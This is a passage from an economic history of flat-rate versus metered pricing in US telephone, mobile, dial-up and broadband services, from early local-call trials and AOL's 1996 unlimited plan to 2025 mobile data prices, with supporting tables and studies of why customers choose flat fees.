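Here Q is minutes of calling, P is the price in cents a minute, and A is the amount of calling when P is zero. The elasticity is 0.096 × P, or about 0.1 at a cent a minute. Each extra cent cuts calling by about 9 per cent, whether the price goes from zero to one cent or from one to two. The formula therefore assumes there is no special jump in calling at a price of zero, whatever the data show.

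Brander and his co-authors doubted that the data could support any particular formula, because the experiment used only three charges per call and three per minute, including zero, and many different curves fit so few points. They also thought the estimates were somewhat low, because the model ignored inflation and the evening discounts. Data from Colorado provide a rough check at a much higher price. In 1969 and 1970 Mountain Bell sold unlimited calling to a wider area around a customer's own exchange for a fixed fee. In 1971 it switched to a smaller fee that covered 60 minutes, with a charge of 8 cents for each additional minute. Customers who bought both plans made 63.5 per cent fewer calls and talked for 76.7 per cent fewer minutes after the change. The Illinois formula, adjusted for inflation, predicts falls of 47 and 68 per cent. The Colorado figures leave out households that gave up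 the service, and calls to a wider area are not quite local calls, but the result suggests that the Illinois estimates were not too high.

The trial also disappointed GTE. Its revenue fell significantly, and metering did not spread the load on the exchanges more evenly, although relieving the busiest hours is one of the main reasons to meter. About 60 per cent of customers could pay less than before, and around half came to prefer the new prices. Heavy users cut their calling by a larger percentage than light users. This is a problem for a company that wants to make metering optional, because heavy users have the most reason to keep the flat fee.

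The Bell System's trials offered customers a choice, usually of a cheap plan with few calls, a middle plan and an unlimited plan for a flat fee. To the company's surprise, most people kept the flat fee, including over 60 per cent of customers who made almost no calls. Investigators found that people overestimated how much they called, as well as fearing a large bill and disliking having to keep count. Odlyzko thinks the fear of large bills mattered most.

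In Juniper, Florida, 88 per cent of customers chose the flat rate, which gave them unlimited local calls for $10.95 a month. The other plans cost $9.05 with $5.10 worth of calls included, or $6.90 with $2.00 worth. A four-minute daytime call to a nearby exchange cost 8 cents, so the flat rate was the cheapest plan for anyone who made more than about 88 such calls a month. The median flat-rate household in AT&T's data made 93 local calls. By that measure, roughly half of flat-rate customers saved money, or somewhat fewer once discounts on calls are counted. Many of the rest paid extra for the flat rate, but they were a smaller share of customers than the 88 per cent who chose it.

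Public opposition was so strong that some states passed laws forbidding companies to withdraw flat-rate plans. But metering survived in some places. In 2001 Verizon, which had absorbed GTE, still charged 3.4 cents per local call, regardless of length, in some of its Illinois exchanges.

### The falling price of long distance

Long-distance calls were rare and expensive at first, and the price depended heavily on distance. Odlyzko gives AT&T's daytime prices for a three-minute call from New York. The table shows how fast those prices fell per year, before and after adjusting for US consumer prices, which roughly tripled between 1917 and 1970.

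| Call from New York to | 1917 | 1970 | Yearly decline | Yearly decline after inflation | Halving time after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | $0.75 | $0.50 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 24 years |
| Chicago | $5.00 | $1.05 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 14 years |
| San Francisco | $18.50 | $1.35 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 10 years |

Before adjusting for inflation, the San Francisco price halved about every 14 years. In 1970 dollars, the 1917 call cost about $56. The price fell by two-thirds between 1936 and 1946 but by only a tenth over the next 13 years. These are list prices for weekday calls, and AT&T also sold cheaper night calls from 1919 and cheaper Sunday calls from 1936, so the average caller may have paid less than the table shows.

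Distance came to have less effect on the price of a call. The San Francisco call cost 25 times as much as the Philadelphia call in 1917 and less than three times as much in 1970. Odlyzko argues that phone companies often charged by distance because people valued longer-distance calls more, not because those calls cost much more to provide. Prices fell even further on the longest routes. A three-minute call from New York to London cost $75 in 1927, or about 200 hours' work at average pay, and $0.30 in 1999, or about a minute's work.

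By 2000 American companies collected about 10 cents a minute for long-distance calls, compared with 45 cents a minute for the 1970 call to San Francisco. The two figures imply a decline of 4.9 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent after inflation, which halves the real price about every 7 years. This overstates the fall for a typical caller, because the 1970 price is for a weekday call on one of the longest routes and the 2000 figure is an average over all calls. The price of computation fell several times faster than even this rate.

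Long-distance calling grew by about 11 per cent a year for 70 years despite metering, from about 160,000 calls per business day on the Bell System in 1930 to about 300 million on AT&T alone in 2000. Lower prices, higher incomes, a larger population and more telephones all contributed. Callers also responded quickly to small changes in the tariff. When AT&T introduced a lower rate after 9 p.m. in 1963, calls between 9 and 10 p.m. doubled.

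### Access charges and the first unlimited plans

Long-distance competition began before unlimited plans, and for some time it only lowered the price per minute. In July 1980, MCI, which carried calls between cities on its own microwave links, charged 45 to 65 per cent less than Bell on the routes from New York that Brander and his co-authors list. A 16-minute call to Los Angeles cost $2.36 with MCI and $4.27 with Bell.

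After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, long-distance companies had to pay the local companies for each minute that a call used the local network. These payments, called access charges, partly continued the old subsidy. The wire to a house costs about the same however often anyone uses it, but regulators assigned part of that cost to long-distance service and recovered some of it by the minute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had planned to move the interstate share of the cost to a flat monthly charge on each line over seven years, but per-minute charges lasted longer than that.

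blog.majid.info's *Too cheap to meter*, whose author had managed a large telephone billing project, puts the access charge at 6 cents a minute and blames it for the long plateau in long-distance prices at about 10 cents. *Why Do the Poor and the Less-Educated Pay More for Long-Distance Calls?* also finds that access charges were the largest part of the marginal cost of an ordinary long-distance call. They set a floor under prices rather than the price itself. After Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in 1996, basic rates rose several-fold when measured as a markup over access charges, and customers with similar calling habits could pay different prices for the same service, depending on what they had agreed with a salesperson over the telephone.

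The companies competed through discount plans, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists AT&T's Reach Out America and MCI's Friends and Family among the popular plans of the early 1990s. Pricing became simpler later in the decade. From 1997, prices no longer depended on distance, and some of the most popular plans charged the same rate at all hours. In the autumn of 1998, Sprint offered unlimited weekend calls for $25 a month. Access charges were 6 cents a minute, so the fee covered them for just under seven hours of calls. Sprint could therefore afford the offer if the average subscriber talked for less than about an hour and a half each weekend.

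In July 2000, FCC rules known as CALLS sharply cut access charges. Unlimited plans covering every day of the week followed within a few years. SBC, a large local telephone company, sold unlimited local and domestic long-distance calls for $49 a month, and MCI had a rival plan called The Neighborhood. If the first of these plans dates to about 2002, it came 85 years after the start of Odlyzko's price series and well over a century after the first intercity lines of the 1880s.

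Whether a seller could profit from flat-rate long distance depended heavily on the access charge. Suppose $20 of a $49 plan pays for the local line, leaving $29 for long distance, and the average subscriber used to make 290 minutes of long-distance calls a month at 10 cents a minute. At 6 cents a minute, access charges on those calls come to $17.40. If subscribers double their calling because they are no longer charged by the minute, the access charges rise to $34.80 and the plan loses money before the seller has paid for anything else. At 1 cent a minute, access charges on the doubled calling come to $5.80, leaving $23.20 for other costs and profit.

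The order of events suggests that regulation triggered the switch to unlimited plans. Retail prices had fallen for more than 80 years without ending per-minute billing, and they had levelled off in the last few years before unlimited plans, so no particular retail price seems to have set off the change. Long-distance companies had also competed for two decades, but they all faced the same access charges and could not compete them away. When regulators cut those charges, the cost of an extra minute fell for all of them at once.

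Competition is probably why companies passed the saving on to customers as unlimited plans instead of just cheaper minutes. SBC and MCI were both trying to sell households all of their telephone service, and a single price for everything was attractive. SBC had an advantage because it owned the local wires, so access charges on its own customers' calls were partly payments to itself. Mobile companies had also begun to include long-distance calls in their monthly plans, starting with AT&T in 1998.

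The expense of billing was another reason to stop metering, according to the blog. France Telecom, for example, spent almost half a billion dollars on a billing system that it abandoned. But such costs don't explain why metering ended when it did, since the companies had paid them for decades.

The increase in long-distance calling caused by unlimited plans is hard to measure because households were moving their calls to mobile phones in the same years. Landline plans did not return to per-minute charges. Around 2000, some countries outside the United States that had metered local calls for decades were bringing back limited flat fees, mainly to encourage internet use.

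## Mobile calls and data

American mobile phone companies first charged for calls by the minute, then sold monthly allowances, and from 2008 sold unlimited calling. AT&T offered its first iPhone customers unlimited mobile data, stopped offering it to new customers in 2010, and restored it in 2017, but slowed service for heavy users when the network was busy.

### Buying minutes in bulk

Commercial mobile service began in the United States in 1983. Customers paid by the minute for calls they made and received, and they paid more for long distance and for roaming (using another company's network).

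In May 1998 AT&T replaced these charges with a large allowance. Its Digital One Rate plan cost $90 a month for 600 minutes, $120 for 1,000 or $150 for 1,400, with long distance and roaming included. AT&T was taking a risk, and Odlyzko compares it to an insurer. It paid other companies 35 to 55 cents for each minute its customers roamed, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. At 45 cents, 200 minutes of roaming would cost AT&T the whole $90. But AT&T expected most calls to stay on its own network, and many customers never used their full allowance.

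Many in the industry derided the plan, but it had 850,000 customers by the end of 1998, and AT&T struggled to supply enough phones and network capacity. Bell Atlantic soon offered 1,600 minutes for $160. By mid-2000 nearly all the large companies sold similar plans, with the cheapest costing about $20 a month for only 20 minutes (FCC, 2000).

Average use rose 38 per cent, from 130 minutes a month in late 1998 to 180 a year later, according to the industry association CTIA. Two other analysts put the rise at 20 per cent. Odlyzko credits the new plan with the increase, but its 850,000 customers were about 1 per cent of the country's 69 million subscribers at the end of 1998. Most of the increase must have come from rivals' plans, falling prices and the spread of digital phones. One analyst found that the median price for someone who used 240 minutes a month fell from 21 to 15 cents a minute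 during 1999, while someone who used 60 minutes still paid 40 cents. Another analyst complained that companies were dropping the cheap local plans that suited more than 90 per cent of customers.

The table shows average monthly revenue per subscriber divided by average minutes of use. The revenue figures come from the FCC's *Mobile Wireless Services* (2024), and the minutes come from the FCC's yearly reports, some as summarised by RCR Wireless and Converge Digest.

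| Year | Minutes per subscriber per month | Revenue per subscriber per month | Revenue per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 130 | $47.23 | 36 cents |
| 1999 | 180 | $46.39 | 26 cents |
| 2000 | 255 | $48.55 | 19 cents |
| 2002 | 427 | $51.00 | 12 cents |
| 2004 | 580 | $52.54 | 9 cents |

Revenue per minute fell by 21 per cent a year over these six years, or 23 per cent after inflation, halving about every three years. The FCC's figures, which differ slightly, show revenue of 21 cents a minute in 2000, down 64 per cent since 1993 (RCR Wireless). That implies about 58 cents in 1993 and a decline of roughly 9 per cent a year before Digital One Rate.

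After 1998, the average bill rose slightly while customers talked four and a half times as long, so revenue per minute fell faster than before. This was not quite a price cut in the usual sense, because revenue per minute falls when customers use more of their allowance, even if the company doesn't change its prices.

### Unlimited calls

The first unlimited mobile plans were local. A service in Chattanooga, Tennessee, later sold as Cricket, offered unlimited local calls from early 1999, and by 2000 it cost $29.95 a month. It signed up 22,000 customers in ten months, about 7 per cent of the people it could reach. The 61 per cent of customers who used it as their main phone talked an average of 1,000 minutes a month, more than five times the national average. Much of that calling probably replaced local landline calls, which were usually free.

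The large national companies followed in February 2008, 25 years after mobile service began. Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile all offered unlimited calling for about $100 a month, according to Fortune (2008). Until then Verizon's basic plans had ranged from $40 for 450 minutes to $200 for 6,000, so the new fee halved the heaviest callers' bills. The fee was also about twice what the average subscriber paid, and Verizon expected only 13 to 15 per cent of customers to choose the plan.

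There is no sign that use jumped after calling became unlimited. Subscribers of the national carriers averaged 820 minutes a month in late 2005 (Converge Digest). Americans talked for about 2.8 trillion minutes on mobile networks in 2015 (Fortune, 2016), which works out at roughly 650 minutes a month per connection. The two averages are not strictly comparable, since the later one counts tablets and other devices that make few calls. But total minutes also fell, to about 2.4 trillion in 2024, when unlimited calling was standard (RCR Wireless' *Cellular by the numbers*, 2025). By then people had other ways to reach each other, and calls still took time even when they were free.

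### Why radio stayed scarce

Phone companies can add capacity to a wired route by laying more fibre or putting better equipment at each end. But mobile phones in the same area, called a cell, share a limited band of radio frequencies, so a customer who downloads a lot at a busy hour can slow the others in the cell. To add capacity, a company can buy rights to more frequencies, build more masts so that each one serves fewer people, or install technology that carries more data over the same band, all of which cost money.

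Odlyzko found that phone companies compressed voice calls less and less as capacity on wires became cheap, even on long undersea cables, but compressed every call on mobile networks. The gap in data prices was even wider. Wireless service for the Palm VII, a handheld computer, cost $9.99 a month for 50 kilobytes and $200 for each additional megabyte. At about the same time, home internet users with modems were paying an effective 30 cents a megabyte.

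Scarcity matters more because the traffic that uses the most data is often worth the least per megabyte. Odlyzko later estimated that customers paid about $1,000 a megabyte for text messages, $1 for mobile calls and 1 cent for home internet use. In 2009 the British mobile company O2 said that one YouTube video on a smartphone could take up as much capacity as 500,000 text messages sent at once (GSMA Intelligence). A company with a full cell therefore has good reason to discourage video.

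### AT&T withdraws unlimited data

AT&T sold the first iPhone in 2007 with unlimited data, eight years after the Palm VII appeared. In December 2009 the company told investors that 3 per cent of iPhone users generated 40 per cent of the data traffic on its network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T may penalize iPhone users who hog data* (2009). GSMA Intelligence gives the same shares for all of AT&T's smartphone customers. If those shares describe smartphone traffic, the average user in the top 3 per cent consumed about 22 times as much data as the average user in the rest. AT&T wanted the heavy users to cut back so they would not crowd out others in the same cells.

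In June 2010 AT&T replaced its unlimited data plan with two plans that had monthly allowances. New customers could pay $15 a month for 200 megabytes (MB), plus $15 for each additional 200 MB, or $25 a month for 2 gigabytes (GB), plus $10 for each additional GB. Customers who already had unlimited data could keep it.

The new plans were cheaper for most people. AT&T said 65 per cent of its smartphone customers used less than 200 megabytes a month and 98 per cent used less than 2 GB. The old plan cost $30, so the lightest users could halve their bills. But someone who used 10 GB would pay $25 plus eight charges of $10, or $105. Analysts put the average iPhone user at about 800 megabytes (RCR Wireless), or about $31 a gigabyte on the $25 plan. A customer who used all 2 GB paid $12.50 a gigabyte, one sixteen-thousandth of the Palm VII's rate.

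This was a return to metering while the cost of carrying data was falling, but use was growing faster than AT&T's network. Despite the allowances, total mobile data use in the United States rose 123 per cent between 2010 and 2011 and 69 per cent the year after, and it more than doubled in 2015. Smartphones were spreading, and many early customers had kept their unlimited plans, so the totals do not show how much allowances reduced use among the customers who had them. By 2015 the average connection used about 2.3 GB a month, more than the allowance that had covered 98 per cent of AT&T's smartphone customers five years earlier.

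AT&T also began slowing data speeds for customers who had kept unlimited plans, once they used a certain amount of data in a month. The FTC sued, alleging that the company had not properly disclosed this, and AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million to settle.

### Slower service instead of a bill

Verizon ended unlimited data for new customers in 2011. Sprint and T-Mobile, the two smaller national carriers, kept unlimited plans or soon restored them. In August 2016 both made unlimited data their main offer, and Verizon and AT&T followed in February 2017.

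The government's price index for mobile service fell 10.7 per cent in 2017, after falling by no more than 3.8 per cent in any year from 2002 to 2016. It had also fallen by more than 10 per cent a year from 1999 to 2001, when companies were copying Digital One Rate. The index fell fastest when the form of the plans changed, probably in part because it treats more use for the same fee as a price cut. From 1997 to 2023 it fell 52 per cent while consumer prices in general rose 90 per cent, a real decline of about 5 per cent a year, which halves the price every 13 years.

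The new plans had a flat fee and no overage charges, but some had a "soft cap" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024, *FCC Seeks Comment on Broadband Data Caps*), after which the connection slowed for the rest of the month.

Slowing a connection works as a substitute for a charge because it affects data-heavy uses far more than light ones. Suppose a company slows a phone to 128 kilobits a second. Messages and simple emails still arrive quickly, but an hour of video at 3 megabits a second would take more than 23 hours to download. Most people would give up or wait for Wi-Fi. The company has reduced traffic without sending unexpected bills or having to argue over them. Some AI subscriptions also slow down their heaviest users.

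Verizon's 2017 plan used a milder form of throttling. Customers who had used 22 GB in a month got lower priority than others, but only in cells that were busy at the time. This matches the carrier's costs better than AT&T's 2010 pricing, which charged $10 for an extra gigabyte at any time of day. It also gives customers less certainty, because they cannot know in advance how busy a cell will be.

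Companies may also slow service to sell more expensive plans. Odlyzko quotes the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railways left the roofs off third-class carriages to stop people who could afford second class from travelling third, not to save the few thousand francs a roof would cost. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a particular limit protects a crowded network or pushes customers towards a more expensive plan, because companies do not publish how full each cell is.

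### Prices and use up to 2025

The next table takes traffic totals from CTIA publications, including *U.S. Wireless Data Use Skyrockets, Passing 100T Megabyte Milestone* (2024) and *Americans Used More Wireless Data in 2025* (2026), and revenue and subscriber figures up to 2023 from the FCC. The last price applies the 21 per cent falls that CTIA reported for both 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Data carried (trillion megabytes) | GB per connection per month | Revenue per GB |
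|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | almost 10 | 2.3 | about $20 |
| 2021 | 53 | 9.3 | $3.86 |
| 2023 | 100 | 15.7 | $2.14 |
| 2025 | 159 | about 22 | about $1.35 |

Revenue per gigabyte fell about 24 per cent a year over the decade, or by half roughly every two and a half years. As with calls, most of the fall came from people using more data for a similar bill. Monthly revenue per subscriber fell only 25 per cent between 2015 and 2023, while data use per connection rose almost sevenfold. Revenue per gigabyte also includes what customers paid for calls, so it overstates early data prices.

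Total traffic grew more slowly after unlimited plans returned than before. Growth averaged about 33 per cent a year from 2015 to 2023, compared with more than 100 per cent in 2015, when most of the large companies' new customers still had data allowances. Traffic grew 32 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Data Use Up 20 Percent Last Year, CTIA Finds* (2026). Without yearly figures for the customers who switched, nobody can separate the effect of the new plans from the slowdown that comes once most people own a smartphone.

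A typical unlimited plan for one phone cost $55 a month in 2025, 35 per cent less than five years earlier after inflation, according to CTIA's *2026 Wireless Affordability Tracker* (2026). CTIA also lists a $15 plan that the seller calls unlimited, although only the first 5 GB a month come at high speed. Some of the cheapest plans are still metered. Tello, a small company, sold 2 GB with 300 minutes of calls for $8 in 2026, while AT&T charged $25 for 2 GB alone in 2010. That is a decline of only about 7 per cent a year, far slower than the fall in revenue per gigabyte, but it is a better measure of what a light user has gained.

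Some of the recent growth came from home internet service, which mobile companies now sell over the same networks. Nearly 16 million customers had it at the end of 2025, up by 3.9 million in a year. If each home used 300 GB a month, these customers would account for nearly a third of the 2025 total, so the 22 GB average overstates what a phone uses. The growth of this business suggests that the companies have spare capacity in many places. The research firm New Street estimates that the companies could serve about 36 million homes after a radio-frequency auction in 2027. CTIA, which expects traffic to quadruple by 2032, is asking the government to release more frequencies, and its members gain if officials believe that frequencies are still scarce.

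## Household internet access

American households paid for online services by the hour until the mid-1990s, when providers began to sell unlimited use for about $20 a month. America Online (AOL), the largest provider, switched on 1 December 1996, and its members' average time online nearly tripled within a year. Some providers later limited their heaviest users, and home broadband companies have limited heavy data use, but most households still pay nothing extra for another hour online.

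### Paying by the hour

In the early 1990s, a home computer got online by telephoning its provider through a modem, a device that turns data into sounds a phone line can carry. Each call occupied one of the provider's modems until the customer hung up, even if nobody was typing. Hourly charges therefore followed costs fairly closely. Most American households already had free local calls, so only the provider's charge rose with time online.

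CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL at first charged for each email as well. Stranger and Greenstein, in *Pricing at the On-ramp to the Internet*, describe how customers kept their bills down by preparing messages before they connected, then sending and collecting everything in one burst and hanging up. The web did not suit this habit, because people read and clicked while connected.

Time's *AT&T rewires the Net* reported that small providers such as Netcom and PSINet sold unlimited access for $20 to $30 a month, while heavy users of the hourly services could owe hundreds of dollars. AT&T's WorldNet, which opened in 1996, was the first major provider with a flat fee, at about $20. In October 1996, AOL still charged $9.95 for five hours or $19.95 for 20, plus $2.95 for each additional hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AOL to Offer New Price Plan; TV Foray Planned*. Microsoft's online service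 had just announced unlimited access, and AOL was losing customers to cheaper rivals.

On 29 October 1996 AOL announced unlimited use for $19.95 a month, or $14.95 for customers who paid two years in advance (CNNfn's *AOL* (1996)). Light users could pay $4.95 for three hours. Unlimited access reached the mass market 17 years after CompuServe's first evening service for households, in 1979, and four or five years after the first commercial internet providers, in 1991 or 1992.

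Many members would have paid more under the flat fee at their existing level of use. It cost less than the five-hour plan only above about 8.4 hours of use a month, and members averaged about seven. Two-thirds never went over five hours, according to a May 1996 item in Columbia University's *AOL*, a collection of press clippings. AOL planned to move everyone to the new plan unless they objected, which would double the bill of anyone paying only the basic $9.95. Washington state's attorney general argued that this broke consumer-protection law, and AOL agreed to give members more time and information (Southeast Missourian's *New pricing plan*).

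### Busy signals

According to Odlyzko, the average time AOL customers spent online rose from 14 minutes a day in the third quarter of 1996 to 21 in the fourth, then to 31, 38 and 40 in the first three quarters of 1997. Total use rose from an average of 46 million hours a month in the third quarter of 1996 to 102 million in December 1996 and 125 million in January 1997, according to *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (Wettlaufer, 1997), a summary of AOL's call with investors. AOL had tested flat fees before introducing them, but the tests had not suggested growth this large.

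AOL's network could not meet demand, as only 3.5 per cent of subscribers could be online at once (Carlin, 1997, *Web firm caught in popularity net*). In a test that AT&T commissioned, evening callers got through to AOL 36.7 per cent of the time and to AT&T's own WorldNet 93.4 per cent. Some members made the shortage worse by never logging off, because they might not get back on. AOL began asking members every 45 minutes whether they were still there, and disconnected those who did not answer within ten minutes (Los Angeles Times, *AOL Disconnects Subscribers Who Don't Appear to Be Using Service*).

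Customers filed at least four class-action suits, and the attorneys general of 36 states took up the complaints. AOL settled with the states in January 1997, offering refunds of up to $39.90, or two months' fees, and suspending its advertising for February. It set aside $24 million for about a million refunds. It also spent $350 million expanding its network and rented 50,000 modems from other companies, which it paid by the hour, so it was buying metered capacity to supply an unmetered service. It expected to have 350,000 modems by the end of April, up from 200,000 at the start of the year.

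AOL's cost of carrying an hour of use fell by about 20 per cent in the last quarter of 1996, but by February 1997 the average member was online for about 17 hours a month, up from seven. If the hourly cost stayed at its new level, connecting an average member cost AOL nearly twice as much as before, while revenue from membership fees had barely changed, at about $17 per member.

AOL hoped that advertisers and shops would cover the difference. Under hourly pricing, members had in effect paid about $3 an hour to look around an online mall, which discouraged shopping. Revenue from advertising, sales and similar sources rose from about $1.35 to almost $2 per member in one quarter. AOL had also paid the companies that supplied its news and entertainment according to its hourly revenue, so the flat fee led it to renegotiate their contracts, which cost about $25 million.

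In February 1998 AOL announced that the fee would rise to $21.95 from April. Its chairman, Steve Case, said that average use had reached 23 hours a month, each additional minute added to costs, and advertising could not yet cover the growth (CNNfn's *AOL hikes monthly fee* (1998)). Netcom, which had pioneered unlimited access, had already dropped the $19.95 plan as unprofitable. After the increase, AOL members still paid only about 95 cents per hour of use, compared with about $2.40 before the switch.

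Prices at other providers fell too. Stranger and Greenstein collected 19,217 price plans from 5,948 American providers between November 1993 and January 1999. After adjusting for connection speed and hourly limits, they estimate that prices fell by 49 to 58 per cent, or 12 to 15 per cent a year, a rate that halves the price every four to five years. Most of the drop came between January 1995 and May 1996, before AOL's switch. The share of plans that limited hours fell from about half to just over a tenth. Stranger and Greenstein had no subscriber numbers, so their estimates give a tiny provider as much weight as a large one.

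### How much of the growth came from the web

The web was improving quickly at the time, which could explain part of the increase. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,003 online Americans in October 1996 and found that 73 per cent had used the web, up from 21 per cent in 1995. AOL had also released better software and increased its marketing. Use of AOL began growing much faster in October, more than a month before the flat fee took effect, though some members may have been anticipating the change.

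AOL's earlier growth suggests roughly how much use would have risen without unmetered pricing. Members averaged about 10 minutes a day online in late 1995 and 14 in the third quarter of 1996, a growth rate of about 57 per cent a year. At that rate they would have reached 22 minutes by the third quarter of 1997. They actually reached 40, 1.8 times that, even though many could not get a connection for part of that year.

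France is a comparison case because home internet users there paid by the minute for the telephone call throughout the period. The French figures below are for September or January, and AOL's are for the matching quarter.

| Period | AOL members, minutes a day | French home users, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 1996 | 14 | 8 |
| Third quarter 1997 | 40 | 15 |
| First quarter 1998 | 46 | 14 |
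| First quarter 1999 | 55 | 17 |
| First quarter 2000 | 64 | 16 |

French use nearly doubled in the first year without any change in pricing. If improvements to the web had the same effect on AOL's members, the flat fee would account for the remaining increase of about 1.5 times. French use then stayed between 14 and 17 minutes for more than two years, while use by AOL's members rose another 60 per cent. Improvements to the web seem to have kept people online longer mainly where the extra time was free.

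However, the number of French users grew twentyfold, from 150,000 to 3 million, and the later arrivals may have been less keen than the first. AOL also took in millions of newcomers, but from a much larger base. Plans with a monthly allowance could also permit a good deal of use. Before AOL Canada introduced unlimited access, its members averaged almost 35 minutes a day on plans that included 5 or 50 hours a month (InternetNews' *AOL Canada Launches Unlimited Use Pricing Plan*).

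### Britain before and after

British households also paid by the minute for local calls. Many providers charged no subscription because the telephone company gave them a share of the call charges. In a survey of 4,000 homes by the research firm Durlacher, users averaged 130 hours a year online, or about 21 minutes a day. Their answers implied that unmetered access would triple this to 386 hours a year (InternetNews' *Lack of Unmetered Internet Access Harming U.K. Market*).

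The first unmetered British providers lasted only a few months, according to the news site ISPreview, which blames their reliance on national usage averages drawn mostly from metered customers. In its survey of about 600 people, most of them with unmetered providers, 20 per cent said they were online for 8 to 11 hours a day. Readers of a site about internet providers are not typical households, but such people were the most likely to sign up early.

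Later unmetered offers survived. By February 2001 unmetered dial-up cost from £18 a month in Britain and £39 in Germany, and nobody sold it in France or Sweden, according to *UK cheaper than California for unmetered Internet access* (2001) by Oftel, the British telecommunications regulator. Unmetered dial-up served 24 per cent of online homes in Britain in May 2001 and 43 per cent by October 2003, when 36 per cent had metered dial-up and 18 per cent had broadband.

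In an Oftel survey, customers with unmetered plans spent about twice as long online as those who paid by use (Progressive Grocer's *Internet Use Surges in UK*). The comparison overstates the effect of unmetered pricing, since people who expected to be online a lot had the most reason to choose an unmetered plan. ISPreview reports that average British use rose from 25 to 45 minutes a day in one year when only 10 per cent of dial-up providers were unmetered. Metered customers probably accounted for much of that growth.

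Comparisons between European countries are even less clear. Hansard (2001) records a survey in which British users averaged seven hours online a month and Germans 13, although unmetered access cost more than twice as much in Germany. Oftel's figure for Britain in the same year was 7.5 hours a week per home. Homes can contain several users, and Oftel thought a few heavy users had inflated its average, but the gap shows that levels of use from different surveys can hardly be compared.

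### Paying more for a flat fee

Some customers wanted a flat fee even when it cost them more. Odlyzko retells a story about an AOL member who complained of being cheated by hourly charges. Case checked her account and told her she would pay more under the $19.95 plan. She replied that she did not care and was still being cheated. Participants in a Berkeley experiment with internet prices were also willing to pay considerably more in flat fees than they paid by the meter.

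AT&T WorldNet replaced unlimited access with 150 hours a month on 1 May 1998, keeping the price at $19.95 and charging 99 cents for each extra hour (Kwon (1998), in *WorldNet Limits "Unlimited" Access*). The average customer used 25 hours a month, and AT&T said that 97 per cent of customers would pay no more. IBM already charged its heavy users extra, and MCI adopted the same 150-hour limit in May.

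WorldNet's limit of 150 hours a month should have affected almost nobody. In a March 2000 survey that Stranger and Greenstein cite, 90 per cent of users were online for 65 hours a month or less, and in their own data an allowance of more than 100 hours had no consistent effect on a plan's price. But on 15 December 1998 WorldNet brought back unlimited access at $21.95 a month, $2 more than the limited plan (InternetNews' *AT&T Overhauls WorldNet Service* (1998)). That $2 would have bought two hours beyond the limit, so the unlimited plan saved money only for people who were online for more than 152 hours a month, or about five hours a day.

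Odlyzko infers that many customers who came nowhere near 150 hours resented the limit and paid to remove it. AT&T released no figures on who bought the plan, and it said it hoped to attract "power" users from other providers, which would be reason enough to offer it. The evidence from WorldNet's lighter users is firmer. Its cheapest plan cost $9.95 for 10 hours and 99 cents for each additional hour, so it was the better choice for anyone online for less than 20 hours a month. Average use was 25 hours, pulled up by the heaviest users, so many people on the unlimited plan must have been online for less than 20.

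Economists had already found the same pattern in telephone plans. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, modelled how households choose a plan and how many calls they make at each time of day. They found that raising the charge per call had a negligible effect on the company's revenue, because enough households already had a flat fee or switched to one. Their model also showed that households generally preferred flat fees to metered service by more than the difference in bills would explain. Bierlaire (2017), in *Residential Telephone Services*, describes data of this kind from a 1984 survey of 434 Pennsylvania households that chose among two metered and three flat-rate plans. Their average monthly cost would have been $11.49 on the standard metered plan and $14.82 on the local flat rate.

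Lambrecht and Skiera's *Managing Your Customer's Tariff Choice* reviews such studies and reports larger mistakes. Kridel, Lehman and Weisman found in 1993 that 93 per cent of customers had chosen a flat rate, and that nearly 65 per cent of these would have saved money with metered calls. Only 10 per cent of the metered customers would have saved by switching to a flat rate.

Miravete disagrees, based on a 1986 telephone pricing experiment in Kentucky. Only 6 to 12 per cent of flat-rate customers would have saved by paying for each call, while 62 to 67 per cent of metered customers would have saved with the flat rate. Miravete also found that customers switched plans in response to very small differences in cost, which suggests that they learn from their bills.

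The most detailed evidence on internet plans comes from *Paying too much and being happy about it* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006), which uses the records of 10,882 customers of a European provider of DSL, a form of broadband that runs over telephone lines. Customers could choose a small data allowance, a larger one or unlimited data. Lambrecht and Skiera calculated which plan would have been cheapest for each customer over three months, given the data they used.

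| Plan chosen | Small allowance was cheapest | Larger allowance was cheapest | Unlimited was cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance | 93.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Larger allowance | 48.1% | 43.4% | 8.5% |
| Unlimited | 19.8% | 8.4% | 71.8% |

About 28 per cent of the unlimited customers overpaid, as did almost half of those on the larger allowance. The share of unlimited customers who overpaid was far lower than in the 1993 telephone study. More than half of the customers whose plan was too big paid at least twice what the cheapest plan would have cost them. The test may understate overpayment, because unlimited customers might have used less data if they had been charged for usage, and so saved more on a smaller plan.

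A survey of 941 of the customers pointed to three causes. People wanted to avoid bills that varied, they enjoyed the internet more without a meter running, and they overestimated how much they would use in their busiest months. The effort of comparing plans had no clear effect. Customers on too large a plan were no more likely than others to leave the provider, while those on too small a plan were several times more likely to leave. Skiera and Lambrecht (2005), in *Flat-Rate versus Pay-per-Use Pricing*, estimated that customers on too large a plan brought in 87 per cent more long-term profit than they would have on the cheapest one. A provider therefore has reason to sell light users an unlimited plan even if metering costs nothing.

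### Broadband

Cable and DSL connections removed the main reason for charging by the hour. A broadband line stays on all day without occupying a modem that another customer could use, and an idle household sends almost no traffic. The provider's costs depend on how much data it carries at the busiest time, so companies that wanted to limit use began to count gigabytes instead of hours.

In 1996 a typical dial-up plan cost $19.95 a month for 28.8 kilobits a second, or about $690 for each megabit per second of speed. An American household that paid $60 a month for 300 megabits a second in 2025 paid 20 cents for each megabit per second. That price fell by about a quarter a year. After inflation it fell by 26 per cent a year, halving roughly every two and a quarter years. Using $40 or $80 for the 2025 bill would change the yearly rate by about one percentage point. The monthly bill rose by nearly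 half after inflation, since providers mostly sold households more speed instead of charging them less.

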